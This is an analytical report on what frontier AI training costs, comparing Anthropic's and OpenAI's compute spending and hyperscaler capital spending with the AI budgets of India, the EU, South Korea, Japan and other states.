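A year ago, Anthropic did not expect to spend this much on servers. In December 2025 it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on renting them by 2029, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Five months later it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for servers. One month of that contract costs more than twice the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole Grok 4 training run.

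### OpenAI's larger bill

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its figures come from leaks and from what it tells investors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, or almost $1 billion a week, which is roughly triple the 2025 budget. That increase matches the threefold annual growth that You finds for OpenAI, though a plan is weaker evidence than an audited account.

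OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. As of August 2026, OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion, 龙 reports.

No public source shows how OpenAI splits its $50 billion between research and serving customers. If half went to research, OpenAI would be spending five times as much on research compute as it did in 2024.

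### Who pays

Customers now pay for most of this at Anthropic. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers, which left nearly $14 billion for research, salaries and everything else. A better model brings in more customers, and their payments fund the training run for the next one. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

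Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and investors covered the difference. For all of 2025, Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, and OpenAI lost $20.9 billion.

Investors have lost surprisingly little so far. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, which implies that it became a leading lab on about $10 billion of investors' money plus its revenue from customers. A mid-sized state could raise $10 billion, and a finance minister might reasonably ask why that wouldn't be enough to build a leading lab.

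Part of the explanation is that Anthropic used most of that money when frontier runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a newcomer would have to start at today's prices. Anthropic also paid much of its staff in stock, which uses no cash. The unspent $131 billion reassures suppliers who sign contracts for five or ten years. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic offered 801 million new shares in November at $70 to $78 each. The sale would add $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

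Some deals needed further guarantees. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic for $63 billion, and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

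A solvent government has an advantage here because it can borrow against its tax revenue and wouldn't need a chip company to back the loan. It is also less exposed to a bad quarter. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay its suppliers regardless. Kahn quotes Anthropic's warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

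But a state that tried to sell its own model would face the same price pressure, and it would start with no customers. Ministries and hospitals could use the model instead of paying American companies, which would offset some of the cost. To cover the rest, the state would have to persuade businesses to pay for a newcomer's model when they can already buy Claude or ChatGPT. A public lab that spent $10 billion a year on compute would need about $17 billion in annual revenue to match Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of compute spending to sales. By comparison, OpenAI, which has the best-known AI product, took in $13 billion in 2025.

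## What hyperscaler capital spending does and does not show

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing from companies that spend far more than they do. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the latest results of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. Their capital spending was just over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

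| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Company's forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion |

In January the forecasts totaled about $640 billion. To reach the October figures, Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion, although both set records in the third quarter.

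Guidance for 2027 does not include figures yet. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reached a similar figure in June by extending the trend in hyperscaler capex, which had quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

### Differences in accounting

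These totals measure slightly different things. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives Amazon's third-quarter capex as $75.9 billion, nearly $3 billion less than Fitzgerald, who includes finance leases. Under a finance lease, a company commits to years of payments for an asset but pays little cash at the start. Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers only cash, so it isn't strictly comparable with the quarterly figure in the table.

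Microsoft's capex also includes finance leases. Its cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than total capex, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), partly because Microsoft receives equipment in one quarter and pays for it in another. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so the quarter in the table is the first of its fiscal 2027, while the $170 billion forecast is for calendar 2026. In July, FactSet (2026) expected these four companies and Oracle to spend more than $690 billion in "FY26". The four now forecast a higher total even without Oracle, probably partly because Microsoft's fiscal 2026 had already ended.

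Some spending may never appear as capex. Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are providing the remaining $33 billion or so.

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) notes that these run past 2031. Comparing the total, more than $1 trillion, with one year of a government's budget would repeat the mistake of treating a pledge as money already spent.

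### What the money buys

Most of the money goes on computers that wear out or become obsolete within a few years. About 65 percent of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, which the company expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, whose parts last between seven and forty years. At Microsoft, short-lived assets accounted for about three quarters of capital spending, whereas a year earlier they accounted for half. These assets are mainly processors. 陆 (2026) reports in *微软最新财报出炉* that higher memory and storage prices account for part of the spending.

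Not all hyperscaler capital spending is for AI. D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) reports that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon's cloud business accounted for only about $51 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated before the year began that about three quarters of hyperscaler capex would go directly to AI infrastructure. If that share has held, the four companies will spend roughly $550 billion on AI this year.

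The unit in which the industry measures this building is the gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. To combine the two sums, Epoch AI converts the purchase price into a yearly charge that covers both wear and a return for investors:

annual cost = 0.24 × servers and networking + 0.13 × buildings + running costs

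The data centre's estimated cost is about $8.5 billion a year. Working backwards, the $38 billion must be roughly $24 billion of computing equipment and $14 billion of nearly everything else. The annual cost depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful, and ranges from about $13 billion if it lasts three years to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity matters much less. It comes to about $0.6 billion a year at the model's American price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a country where power costs twice as much would pay about 7 percent more overall.

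The model describes a hyperscaler building in the United States, with American tax breaks and long experience of such projects. It counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment. A separate Epoch AI estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt on that basis, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, because cooling and other overheads use some of the supply. When a minister announces a one-gigawatt site, the figure could refer to either computing power or total power.

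A gigawatt of data centres is far more than one training run needs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100s. At the same density, one gigawatt would supply the 400 million chip-hours of the earlier worked example, a run of Grok 4's size, in about nineteen days. A gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, and its owner would need experiments, further models or paying customers to justify the remaining $8 billion. It looks more reasonable as the base for a continuing programme. Its annual cost is more than OpenAI's research compute cost in 2024, but less than half of what Anthropic's research compute probably costs now.

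This year's hyperscaler capital spending would pay for about nineteen such data centres. Most AI computing, however, is not used to build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting both research and serving customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined used 20 to 30 percent. Google and Meta owned about a third, but their frontier labs probably used only half of that.

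However, the frontier labs' share of world compute is growing. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with a combined 20 percent and quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. Together they have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Capex would then be a much better indicator of the cost of frontier AI than it is today.

### Capex as a yardstick

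Brookings compares the 2026 capital spending of five American companies with individual countries' separate projects, worth a few billion dollars each, and concludes that such projects will probably do little to shift the balance of power. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), published three months earlier, calls this kind of comparison misleading because American technology companies need enough computing to provide software to billions of people, far more than a public project needs while it is still developing its first models.

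Brookings and Leicht, an AI policy writer, are partly addressing different questions. Brookings is concerned with who will control the AI that factories, hospitals and power grids depend on, and for that the capacity to serve users is what matters. Leicht is asking what it would take to build a frontier model, and he is right that the four companies' capex greatly overstates it. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is only 7 percent of that capex and includes serving hundreds of millions of users.

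But a public project with no customers would save much less compared with a lab. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers accounted for only about 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill. Leicht himself expects a public project to need about as much computing as one major American lab, because it would run more experiments and would need AI agents to speed up its own research. The saving would also shrink once ministries and hospitals began to use the model.

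Whether the EU's gigafactory tender looks small depends on the comparison. Brookings calls the full €30 billion, most of it private money that the Commission hopes to attract, small beside hyperscaler capital spending. It is about $35 billion, or 5 percent of what the four companies will spend this year. But that is also nearly the price of a one-gigawatt data centre, which could train several frontier models a year. This would require all the chips to be in one place, and the tender allows for up to seven sites. Brookings has a stronger case about the smaller national projects, because $3 billion buys less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

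### Bidding for the same chips

Hyperscaler capex matters even to a government that does not want to match it, because the government and the hyperscalers buy from the same few suppliers. A given amount of computing normally gets cheaper every year, but Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent since the start of the year. The same rise would increase the bill in the worked example from $0.8 billion to just over $1 billion for the same amount of computing.

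The shortage begins in chip factories. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips took 9 percent of the output of one of the most advanced production processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in 2025, and should take 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the hyperscalers hold multi-year contracts with TSMC and memory-chip makers on terms that a newcomer couldn't get quickly. Memory has also become expensive, and Epoch AI finds that it accounts for 63 percent of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

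Even the largest buyers have to wait for capacity. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said it still had more demand than supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon says it installs an AI chip every 14 seconds and that customers take up the capacity almost as fast. Demand may continue to exceed supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for their output is growing about tenfold.

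A middle power willing to pay a high price and accept a delay could probably still buy a cluster of 100,000 H100s. That would be half a percent of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and Amazon installs that many chips in about sixteen days, so the order would not disturb the market. Leicht includes a premium in his costing. He assumes roughly $50 billion per gigawatt of total power, while Epoch AI's typical figure is nearer $30 billion, because his project would have little experience of building data centres and would be entering a contested market. He warns that his numbers could be off by a lot.

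Electricity may be easier to find than chips. Hyperscalers are securing it years ahead, and Alphabet's commitments include energy contracts. But Leicht points to renewable power in Australia, Scandinavia and Iberia, nuclear power in France and Finland, and German industrial sites with large grid connections that factories no longer use. These give some middle powers something to bargain with, but they don't get anyone chips from TSMC sooner.

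### Where private money runs short

The hyperscalers are also reaching the limit of what their operating cash flow can fund. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their capex, measured as cash paid for property and equipment, excluding finance leases. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23 percent a year and capex by about 70 percent. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The date could shift by a quarter either way, depending on which years the trend includes.

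The third-quarter results fit that forecast. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta but still positive at Microsoft. Amazon (2026) reports an outflow of $42.4 billion over twelve months, against an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier, and attributes most of the change to investment in AI. Rijo (2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow fell to negative $9.1 billion despite a profit of $26.2 billion, and calculates that its capex equalled 121 percent of its operating cash flow.

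According to Fitzgerald's totals, the four companies had $62 billion of combined free cash flow in the year to September 2026, compared with $151 billion in the year to June. The later period replaces the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, so free cash flow must have been $88 billion lower in the new quarter than in the old one. The quarterly average in the year to September 2025 was about $52 billion, so combined free cash flow in the latest quarter was very probably negative, perhaps by around $36 billion.

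Alphabet and Meta both ran short earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied. Those trends pointed to the first quarter of 2027 for Alphabet and the third for Meta. One-off costs explain some of this. Alphabet paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for the chip systems it now sells. Meta agreed to an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026), although it may not have paid all of it yet.

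A company that runs out of free cash flow can still have money to spend. The Decoder points out that all five companies are profitable and that all except Oracle hold large cash reserves. They can also borrow and sell shares. By early June they had raised $255 billion in 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). They will need more, because their annual capex should rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their cash flow by only about $340 billion, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026).

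Shareholders have begun to object to the spending. Alphabet lost almost 13 percent of its value, about $500 billion, on the day after its results, though weak growth in its search business also contributed. Capex can't keep growing at its present rate, however it is financed. Epoch AI expects the world's AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Once the leading labs have taken over most of the existing supply of compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require capex to more than double annually.

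If investors forced hyperscalers to cut capital spending, the companies would order fewer chips, and a government with cash could buy or rent chips for less. A finance ministry would be unwise to count on this happening soon. In the quarter when Alphabet ran $9 billion short, it raised $41 billion by selling shares and bonds.

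## What governments have budgeted for AI

More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have put money into their own computing, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). India, the European Union, South Korea and Japan have all done so, with headline figures ranging from about $1 billion to more than $230 billion. The part that could pay for training a model is far smaller. For each of the four, a full year of that funding is less than the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

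The dollar figures below use rounded exchange rates of 90 rupees, 1,450 won or 155 yen to the dollar, and $1.17 to the euro. A 10% error in any of these rates would not change the comparisons much.

### India

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years. A crore is ten million, so the total is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.15 billion, all of it public money. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) gives the breakdown:

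| Component | Crore rupees | Million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563 | 507 |
| Foundation models | 1,971 | 219 |
| Start-up financing | 1,943 | 216 |
| Skills | 883 | 98 |
| Application development | 689 | 77 |
| Datasets | 200 | 22 |
| Overheads and contingency | 103 | 11 |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 2 |

The ministry originally described the second item as an "innovation centre" that would develop large models trained on Indian data. A later reply to the Parliament of India lists it as "foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that others can adapt. This item and the computing money total 6,535 crore rupees, or about $145 million a year, which could in principle pay for training. That is a generous count, because the computing money also supports students, researchers and start-ups with no plans for a large model.

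India has spent very little of the total so far. The original budgets in the next table come from Menon's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (2026), written for the Delhi institute PRS Legislative Research. The revised budgets and spending figures come from ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026).

| Financial year (April to March) | Original budget, crore rupees | Revised budget | Spent |
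|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 257 by the end of December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | | |

The mission spent 276 crore rupees, or about $31 million, in its first 21 months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends that much on computing in about seven hours.

Officials told a parliamentary committee that it had taken time to set up the institution, consult interested groups and write guidelines. The delay then cost the mission money. According to the committee's report to the Parliament of India, the finance ministry cut the electronics ministry's 2025–26 budget because the electronics ministry had spent too little in the first half of the year. The report lists the AI mission among the schemes that had underspent. For 2026–27, the electronics ministry asked for 2,000 crore rupees for the mission and received half.

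Even if India spends all of its revised budget for 2025–26 and its budget for 2026–27, it will have used only 18 percent of the five-year total after three years. To spend the rest on time, it would need to spend about 4,300 crore rupees in each of the last two years, more than four times the current budget. It will more likely extend the programme or leave some of the money unspent.

Some sources give larger figures for money already spent. The Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (February 2026) reports that more than 1,100 crore rupees in computing subsidies had been "disbursed", over 85 percent of it for Indian generative models. The government had recorded only a quarter of that amount as spending by December, so it can't have paid out the full sum. The figure most likely covers subsidies that officials had approved. A personal website, veda.ng, cites a parliamentary reply that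 the agency running the mission had received 401 crore rupees by 9 February. All three figures could be correct, since an agency can approve a subsidy long before it pays, and can receive money before it spends it.

#### Chips that the government does not own

India reports much faster progress on chips. The government's Press Information Bureau announced in December 2025 that the mission had reached 38,000 chips, against an initial target of 10,000. Yet a few months later, members of the parliamentary committee complained about delays in procuring the original 10,000.

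The two accounts differ because the government has mostly subsidised chip rentals instead of buying chips. It invites private companies to offer time on machines they own or will buy, accepts the lowest hourly price for each type of chip, and pays part of the bill when an approved user rents one. The 38,000 chips are those that companies have agreed to offer, and they count towards the target before anyone has used them or the government has paid anything.

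Many of the chips have had no users. The Economic Times, as cited by veda.ng, reported that companies had committed 33,099 chips, that the mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and that users were running 7,418, or 22 percent of those committed. An official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) that there was "not enough uptake" in India. The government therefore plans to let the companies rent their chips to customers worldwide at commercial rates, so that the companies stay profitable until Indian demand grows.

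A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips linked together in one place, so India can have idle chips and still lack the computing for one. In the first round of bidding, ten companies offered a total of 18,693 chips, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 newer H200s. Even if all 14,376 of these Nvidia chips were in one building and were used for nothing else, they would take more than three years to supply the 400 million chip-hours in the earlier worked example, a run about the size of Grok 4's.

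The lowest bid for an H100 was about 140 rupees an hour, or $1.56, near the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume. At that price, the mission's five-year computing budget would pay for about 326 million H100-hours, roughly four fifths of one such run. The budget would buy more hours if users paid part of the cost, as they normally do, but someone other than the mission would have to fund their share.

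The best-known recipient is Sarvam, a start-up that the government chose in April 2025 to build a large Indian model. According to press reports collected by veda.ng, Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours, which is less than 5 percent of the worked example. This cost 246.71 crore rupees (about $27 million), of which the government paid 40 percent. The state may recover part of the subsidy. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the support is in securities that can convert into shares. The same report mentions a $300 million funding round for Sarvam, nearly ten times what the whole mission had spent by December 2025.

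The government has since widened its support. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals for foundation models, including eight for small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). It had also approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, totalling 9.3 million chip-hours. That total probably excludes the main model builders, since Sarvam's allotment alone was about twice as large. The government has also ordered its own AI system, rated at 1.1 exaflops (1.1×10¹⁸ operations per second). If the rating refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the system is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s.

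The government made a bigger change in October. It will buy five years of time on the next 10,000 chips from the winning companies and pass it on to users as they apply. The lowest bids included 57 rupees an hour for an older Intel chip and 168 rupees for an AMD one, according to Business Standard. Five years of 10,000 chips is 438 million chip-hours, which would cost between 2,500 crore and 7,400 crore rupees at those prices. The upper figure is well above the mission's whole computing budget. The purchase would give the companies the guaranteed income they need to attract investors, but it would leave the government paying for idle chips if demand stayed weak.

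India is already planning a successor to the IndiaAI Mission. *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (telecomlive, 2026) describes a shift towards research, wider use of AI and help for small businesses.

### The European Union

Companies and investors had promised €150 billion of InvestAI's €200 billion through a separate industry initiative. The European Commission added the other €50 billion, including the gigafactory money. Public money could therefore make up at most a quarter of the total, and probably less, because the Commission expected some of its €50 billion to come from private investors.

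The clearest public sum is the €10 billion maximum in the July 2026 gigafactory call. Spread over five years, that is about $2.3 billion a year, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic spends on computing in three months. But no single lab would receive it, because the money may be split between seven sites, and each site's private investors will want paying customers.

A single site could still be useful for training. If the €30 billion in public and private money that the Commission hopes for were split equally among seven sites, each would get about $5 billion. At Epoch AI's typical cost for an American data centre, this would buy roughly 0.13 gigawatts, or the equivalent of about 118,000 H100s. A lab with the whole site to itself could complete the worked example's training run in less than five months. The EU would have difficulty reserving a site for one lab for that long, because seven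 host countries and their investors would all want a share of the time.

The most direct public support for frontier models is the chip time that seven member states plan to give their new research laboratory. A single training run the size of Grok 4's would use four years of that chip time. The laboratory could buy more with its private partners' money, but that money also has to pay the researchers.

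The Commission also adopted its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, says the act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The proposal doesn't authorise any spending, and member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on the text. More data centres would help a European lab only if it could afford to rent them, and American cloud companies could take up the new capacity just as easily.

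### South Korea

South Korea's 2026 budget allocates about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) to AI, roughly three times the 2025 amount. This is the largest single-year sum in any of the four programmes, and it is budgeted rather than pledged. It equals about 70 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute in one quarter.

Most of South Korea's AI budget has little to do with training a frontier model. When President Lee Jae-myung presented the plan to parliament in November 2025, he assigned 2.6 trillion won to bringing AI into industry, daily life and public services. The other 7.5 trillion won was for training people and building infrastructure, including another 15,000 advanced chips, which would bring the government to its target of 35,000. At $40,000 each, the price used earlier, those 15,000 chips would cost $600 million, less than a tenth of the AI budget, though the newest chips cost more.

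If all 35,000 chips were H100s in one place, they could supply 400 million chip-hours in about sixteen months. Many of the chips would be faster than H100s, but universities, companies and ministries will share the capacity.

South Korea's funding specifically for large models goes through a competition that began in August 2025. The government picked five teams, including groups led by LG, SK Telecom and the internet company Naver, and promised them about 530 billion won in chips, data and hiring support. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained in 2027. If the support lasts about two and a half years, it comes to roughly $150 million a year across all the teams. Eliminating teams is a sensible way to spend a small budget because the remaining teams can use the chips that the others give up, but it also means that the government pays several teams to learn the same lessons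 at the start.

South Korea's largest figure is the 150 trillion won (about $103 billion) National Growth Fund, which runs for five years. Half is to come from government-guaranteed bonds and half from banks, pension funds and other investors. The government plans to put about 30 trillion won, or $4 billion a year, into AI and the rest into chips, batteries, medicines and other industries. Much of the fund will consist of loans and infrastructure finance. It could help a company build a data centre that has tenants, but a lab with no revenue would struggle to repay a loan for a training run that produced an uncompetitive model.

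Chatham House also reports a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI, announced in June 2025. This is close to the 100 trillion won that Lee had promised in his election campaign to raise for AI from public and private sources. Comparing it with the 2026 budget would wrongly suggest that Korea had cut its AI spending by nine tenths, because the two figures cover different things.

### Japan

In November 2024, Japan's government announced a framework to provide 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) for chips and AI combined by the financial year 2030. About 6 trillion yen was to be grants and research contracts, and the rest investments and loan guarantees. Chips have been the priority, and the best-known beneficiary is Rapidus, a company trying to manufacture advanced chips in Hokkaido.

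Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the government would provide about 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) over five years to a new company, with SoftBank among its backers, to build a large domestic foundation model. This is $1.3 billion a year, and the most money that any of the four has aimed at a single model-building effort. The trade ministry's budget for the 2026 financial year included 387 billion yen for domestic models, data infrastructure and AI for robots. If all of that went to models, Japan would spend $2.5 billion in the year, a quarter of Anthropic's spending in three months.

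With $1.3 billion a year, Japan could probably rent the computing for one frontier run each year, but it could not also pay for the research that normally comes first. OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final runs. A Japanese lab that divided the $1.3 billion the same way would have about $130 million a year for final runs, and less after paying staff.

At least part of this money seems to be for Noetra, the project with plans for about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A photograph published with Christoph's article shows Noetra's president with the trade minister and Nvidia's chief executive at an event that the ministry hosted in July 2026. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $1.1 billion, about a sixth of the trillion yen, and the newest ones would cost more. Noetra's focus on robots and industry may suit Japan well, but it means that even Japan's budget for AI models is not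 all for a general model to rival Claude or ChatGPT.

### Canada, the United Kingdom and the Gulf

Canada has promised up to C$2 billion over five years through its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, divided between commercial data centres, public supercomputers and subsidies that help smaller companies rent computing. The United Kingdom has set aside up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies, alongside a larger expansion of public research computers. Chatham House judges fully homegrown AI unrealistic for the UK on economic and practical grounds. Neither country's budget is large enough to suggest that its government considers fully homegrown AI realistic.

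The United Arab Emirates has committed to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure, according to Chatham House, and Saudi Arabia aims to attract at least $20 billion. The Emirati sum could buy about five one-gigawatt data centres at the typical cost given by Epoch AI. But the first large project is a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI is a partner, so much of this money may go to data centres that host American models.

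### How much could train a model

The table shows the four programmes on the same basis. The EU has two rows because the gigafactories and the new laboratory draw on public money very differently. The last column compares each annual sum with the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter.

| Programme | Headline sum | Years | Public share | Part available for training models | That part per year | Share of one Anthropic quarter |
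|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: IndiaAI Mission | 10,372 crore rupees ($1.15 billion) | 5, from 2024 | All | 6,535 crore rupees for computing and foundation models | $0.15 billion | 1.5% |
| EU: InvestAI | €200 billion ($234 billion) | Several, not uniform | At most €50 billion | €10 billion of public money for gigafactories, if spread over 5 years | $2.3 billion | 24% |
| EU: research laboratory | More than €1 billion ($1.2 billion) | 5 | Chip-hours, plus an EU contribution that still needs approval | 100 million public chip-hours a year | $0.15–0.3 billion | 2–3% |
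| South Korea: 2026 AI budget | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) | 1 | All | 530 billion won for the model competition, over about 2.5 years | $0.15 billion | 1.5% |
| Japan: AI and chip framework | 10 trillion yen ($65 billion) | To financial year 2030 | All, including investments and guarantees | 1 trillion yen for a domestic model, over 5 years | $1.3 billion | 13% |

These figures are budgets and plans, and actual spending can fall far below them, as it has in India. The Indian and gigafactory figures are also upper limits because they assume that model builders get all the computing. The Korean figure is a lower limit because the teams may also use some of the government's other chips.

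The four programmes' annual budgets total about $4 billion, or two fifths of Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter. Even if only half of that bill went on research, Anthropic would still spend more on research compute in three months than the four programmes would spend in a year.

The sums compare less poorly with the cost of a single final training run. Japan's plan could cover a run of about $1 billion in a year, and so could the gigafactory money if it all went to one project. India's $145 million and South Korea's $150 million could not cover such a run, even over five years.

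### What gets counted as AI spending

Chip factories account for much of the difference between headline AI spending and the budgets for models. In July 2026 India's cabinet approved 1.27 lakh crore (1.27 trillion) rupees, or about $14 billion, for its second semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is twelve times the size of the AI mission. Subsidies for chipmaking don't necessarily produce the advanced chips that AI needs. Of the ten projects that India had approved under its first programme by December 2025, Menon counts one chip factory and nine plants that assemble and test chips. These may be good industrial investments, but they won't give Indian labs an alternative to Nvidia soon.

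Like the AI mission, India's chip programme has spent far less than its budget. In 2024–25 it spent 638 crore rupees of a revised budget of 3,816 crore. The ministry explained that it pays companies only after they have signed the necessary agreements and begun to spend their own money. This protects taxpayers, but it lets companies decide when the government's money is paid out.

Japan has also paid heavily for a place in the chip supply chain. In 2024 a state-backed fund bought JSR, which makes light-sensitive coatings for chip production, for $6 billion, nearly as much as the reported five-year budget for a domestic foundation model. Christoph thinks the purchase added little, because export laws already gave Japan power over these coatings. By May 2026 the fund was reportedly considering a sale.

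Loans can make a programme look bigger than it is. India has a research and innovation fund of 1 lakh crore rupees over six years, which covers several fields, including AI, energy, biotechnology and space. The Takshashila Institution explains that the government lends to fund managers at low rates, and they in turn lend to private companies or buy stakes in start-ups. The government expects to get much of the money back. It first budgeted 20,000 crore rupees for the fund in 2025–26, then revised that down to 3,000 crore.

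A planned budget can include money that a government hopes others will give. India's National Research Foundation has a planned budget of 50,000 crore rupees over five years, but the central government is contributing only 14,000 crore. Companies, charities, public enterprises and international bodies are supposed to provide the rest.

India's AI mission, its second chip programme and these two research funds add up to about $32 billion for advanced technology. Only 2.3 percent of that is in the two budget lines that could pay for training large models.

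The EU has relabelled existing money as AI funding. When the Commission launched InvestAI, it said the first EU contributions would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. Moving money to AI from another part of the same programme does not increase total funding for European technology.

Chip counts and prices can also mislead. Indian ministers often mention 38,000 chips at 65 rupees (about 72 cents) an hour, but a team training a large model would pay at least double that price. According to veda.ng, bids in May 2025 were as low as 65 rupees only for less powerful chips. An H100 cost 134 rupees an hour on a monthly contract, and Nvidia's newer B200 cost 323 rupees an hour on demand.

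Spending on adoption is the hardest to call misleading, since it often does more for citizens than a national model would. The Takshashila Institution found that every mention of AI in India's 2026 budget speech concerned uses such as farming, accessibility, public administration and education. India mainly wants models that let people use public services in their own languages, and leaves the most advanced reasoning to American and Chinese labs. According to Chatham House, Germany's €5 billion federal AI package also includes training for workers. Governments with these aims did not set out to build a frontier model, so the lack of funding for one is not a failure.

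But Christoph complains that many governments announce large "sovereign AI" budgets without stating what the money should buy, and that the word "sovereign" can justify almost any purchase. He wants finance ministries to ask which national objective a project serves, how much bargaining power it would create, whether the country could use that power, and what else the money could be spent on. He accepts that nobody can foresee every use of a new capability, and suggests small investments with a limit on losses and a fixed date for deciding whether to continue.

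That approach could work for a language model or a public computing service. It suits a frontier programme poorly because the small first stage would produce a model well behind the leaders, and catching up would cost more by the time ministers decided on the second stage.

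## How much a mid-sized state could raise, and for how long

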